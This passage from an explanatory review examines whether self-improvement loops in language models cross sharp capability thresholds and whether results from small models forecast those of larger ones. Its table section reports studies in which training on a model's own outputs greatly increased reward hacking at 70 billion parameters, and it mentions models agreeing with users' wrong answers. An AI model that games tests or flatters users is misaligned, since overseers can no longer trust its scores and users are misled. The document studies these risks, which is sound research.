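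Critics reply that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, scores began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other jumps that remain, including those in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

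Zhao and colleagues disagree with both sides. They trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would therefore see a sudden change, even though the chance of success had risen only a little.

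They also found that no run succeeded with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer, however it was scored. Some runs succeeded at those sizes, but a majority did so only at considerably larger ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ten seeds at each size of Pythia, a family of open language models. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

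A jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring still has real effects on a self-training loop, because most loops choose their training data by the same kind of scoring. With 64 attempts at a problem that needs a 20-token answer, the chance of at least one success is about 5% when the accuracy per token is 70%, 52% when it is 80%, and almost 100% when it is 90%. Steady progress in the base model thus takes the loop from almost no training signal to plenty. Partial credit, such as Sun and colleagues' reward for each test passed, smooths the change in the training signal as well as in measured performance.

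### Two models of the same size

Size alone does not measure the capability a model needs to improve itself, because two models of the same size can respond differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

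A program can check any Countdown answer exactly, so the quality of selection can't explain the difference. Gandhi and colleagues looked instead at four habits in the models' written reasoning:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Before training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. Qwen verified its work and backtracked more as its scores rose, while Llama hardly developed either habit. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times larger, showed these habits more often than the small Llama but less often than the small Qwen, and it rarely backtracked.

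To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that showed them, which they call priming. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Priming with examples whose final answers were all wrong worked equally well. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

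The primed model had outside help, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, wrote the examples. The researchers also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, chosen for these habits and rewritten by a larger Qwen model. Llama again caught up with Qwen-2.5-3B. Text without the habits, rewritten by the same Qwen model, brought little improvement, so Llama was probably not just picking up Qwen's style.

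These experiments show that a model's size and starting success rate together can fail to predict how much it will improve by training on its own output. They cover only one game, and they don't show a change from harm to benefit, since even the unprimed Llama improved. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what appears in successful attempts, so it can't strengthen a useful habit that never appears in them, just as it can't improve a model that never earns a reward.

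### What is the threshold a threshold in?

Experiments that vary a model's size and its training text separately also suggest that the text matters more. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied reinforcement learning to each. They also trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning but didn't gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's initial training made its gains substantially larger.

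Success rate on the problems in question is a better guide. Bansal and colleagues found that base models with a higher pass@k generally also scored higher after reinforcement learning. A higher final score need not mean a larger gain, however. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that gains rose and then fell as the base model's initial training included more hard problems. Gains were largest when that training included some hard problems, adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems longer than any the model had trained on. A small gain can therefore mean either that the base model is too weak or that it has little left to learn, and its success rate shows which is the case.

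For loops that use the model's own judgement, the relevant quantity is J on the answers the model produces. This is why accuracy thresholds such as the 30% that Qi and colleagues proposed for logic puzzles don't carry over to other tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more general threshold for sustained self-improvement, which a system passes when it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of what it is improving. The paper defines the threshold by function because there is no single scale of complexity for language models, and it presents the idea as a hypothesis. Developers can't use it to determine which models have passed until someone turns it into a measurement.

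### The case for forecasting from small models

Developers test new methods on small models first, so it matters for safety whether a loop's failure in a small model is evidence that it will fail in a larger one. Schaeffer concluded from the work on scoring that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities in larger models, as he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

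Several studies have since forecast the results of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues ran 36 combinations of initial training and reinforcement learning on their chess models, which had between 20 and 680 million parameters. They fitted the formula

score = f(pretraining loss) + slope × (log of computation used − log of a reference amount)

and found that pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning almost perfectly in rank order (a correlation of 0.99 at the largest amount of computation). It predicted the score before reinforcement learning less well. The slope was steeper for models that had seen more text. Saved copies of a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters followed the same pattern. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a similar law to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the results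 of one with 72 billion.

The choice of measure affects how far such forecasts extend. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used two video games and found that results from small runs predicted those of runs with up to 100 times as much computation. A rating based on comparisons between players was much easier to predict than the average game score. For language models, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which measures very low success rates by sampling until the model succeeds. Another method fine-tunes small models on a task so that an ability appears at a smaller size than it otherwise would.

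Changes inside a network can also signal that an ability is about to appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 identical small transformers with different seeds and timed when each one learned to continue a repeated pattern. An internal component that attends to the previous token formed about 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost exactly the order in which the models acquired the ability. But when Howe designed a language that rewarded this component for another reason and blocked the ability, the component gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A combined signal that included more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method therefore requires a good understanding of how the ability works, which researchers lack for most reasoning skills.

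Failures seen in smaller models can also occur in larger ones. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that models at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters improved and then collapsed when they trained repeatedly on programs they had written.

### The case that a change of sign defeats the forecast

Forecasts are least useful when the predicted change in accuracy is close to zero. Suppose that a self-training loop changes accuracy by −3, −2 and −1 points in models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. A straight line through these results, with one step for each doubling in size, predicts a gain of 1 point at 16 billion. If each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the prediction has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the data can't show whether the larger model will gain or lose. The three results are still informative because the measured losses shrink as the models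 get larger, a trend that a developer would miss by recording only that the loop failed each time.

When every question depends on one missing skill, as in the last row of the earlier example, there is no trend to extrapolate. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that if an ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, safety tests of earlier versions offer limited assurance about the final model.

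Shen and colleagues' success does not resolve this objection, because their rewards came from known solutions, so J was 1 for every model and could not change sign. Africa and Mani found that the effect of training on misbehaviour did change sign. The table covers methods in which a model generates its own training outputs.

| Trained-in misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell, 7 to 20 billion parameters | Runs in which it fell, 70 billion | Average change at 70 billion |
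|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% | +23.0 points |
| Harmful behaviour spreading from narrow bad training | 61% | 100% | −22.2 points |
| Reliance on accidental cues | 46% | 90% | −25.5 points |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 24% | 40% | +8.2 points |

A developer who tested only the smaller models would have expected this training to reduce reward hacking slightly, but it made reward hacking much worse at 70 billion parameters. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models game tests more consistently, so training for consistency reinforces the habit. Two of the other problems improved with size, so larger models are not always more at risk. The evidence at 70 billion is also thin, because each result comes from ten runs, covering five methods on two versions of the same Llama model with one seed each. The smaller models included several other families, so size may not be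 the only cause of the difference.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Both the problem and the benefit of the remedies shrank as model size increased up to 1.7 billion parameters. The paper does not estimate the size at which the benefit would reach zero, because that size lies outside the range it measured. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recommends small experiments for comparing model designs by their loss, but warns that they have limited power to predict large-scale outcomes when neither loss nor a reliable law for the task itself is available.

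### What tests near the crossing would show

Bansal and colleagues came close to such a test by applying reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved during its initial training. After only 4 billion tokens of initial training, reinforcement learning could raise accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the result depended on the random seed. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token copy, accuracy barely rose and pass@32 fell. The rewards during training looked almost the same as in a successful run, and the difference showed only on held-out problems. By 10 billion tokens, the failures had disappeared.

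This resembles the two groups of runs that Zhao and colleagues found, and it means that one run per model is not enough near a threshold. If 30% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail about 34% of the time, and ten will all fail about 3% of the time.

A fuller test would use many seeds on copies of one model that differ only slightly in capability, and record the change on each question separately. If questions improve one at a time, the number that improve should rise gradually from copy to copy, and different seeds should give similar averages. If all the questions depend on one skill, the runs should split into those that succeed and those that don't, with the share that succeed growing as the copies become more capable. If the jump comes only from how answers are scored, it should disappear when researchers measure partial progress.

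Bansal and colleagues used an answer key, so their experiment tested the zero-reward barrier and not the change of sign in J. A direct test of the argument for a sharp threshold would measure J for each copy before training, then train with the model's own verdicts in place of the key. If the argument is right, copies with negative J should get worse and those with positive J should improve, whatever their size or starting accuracy.
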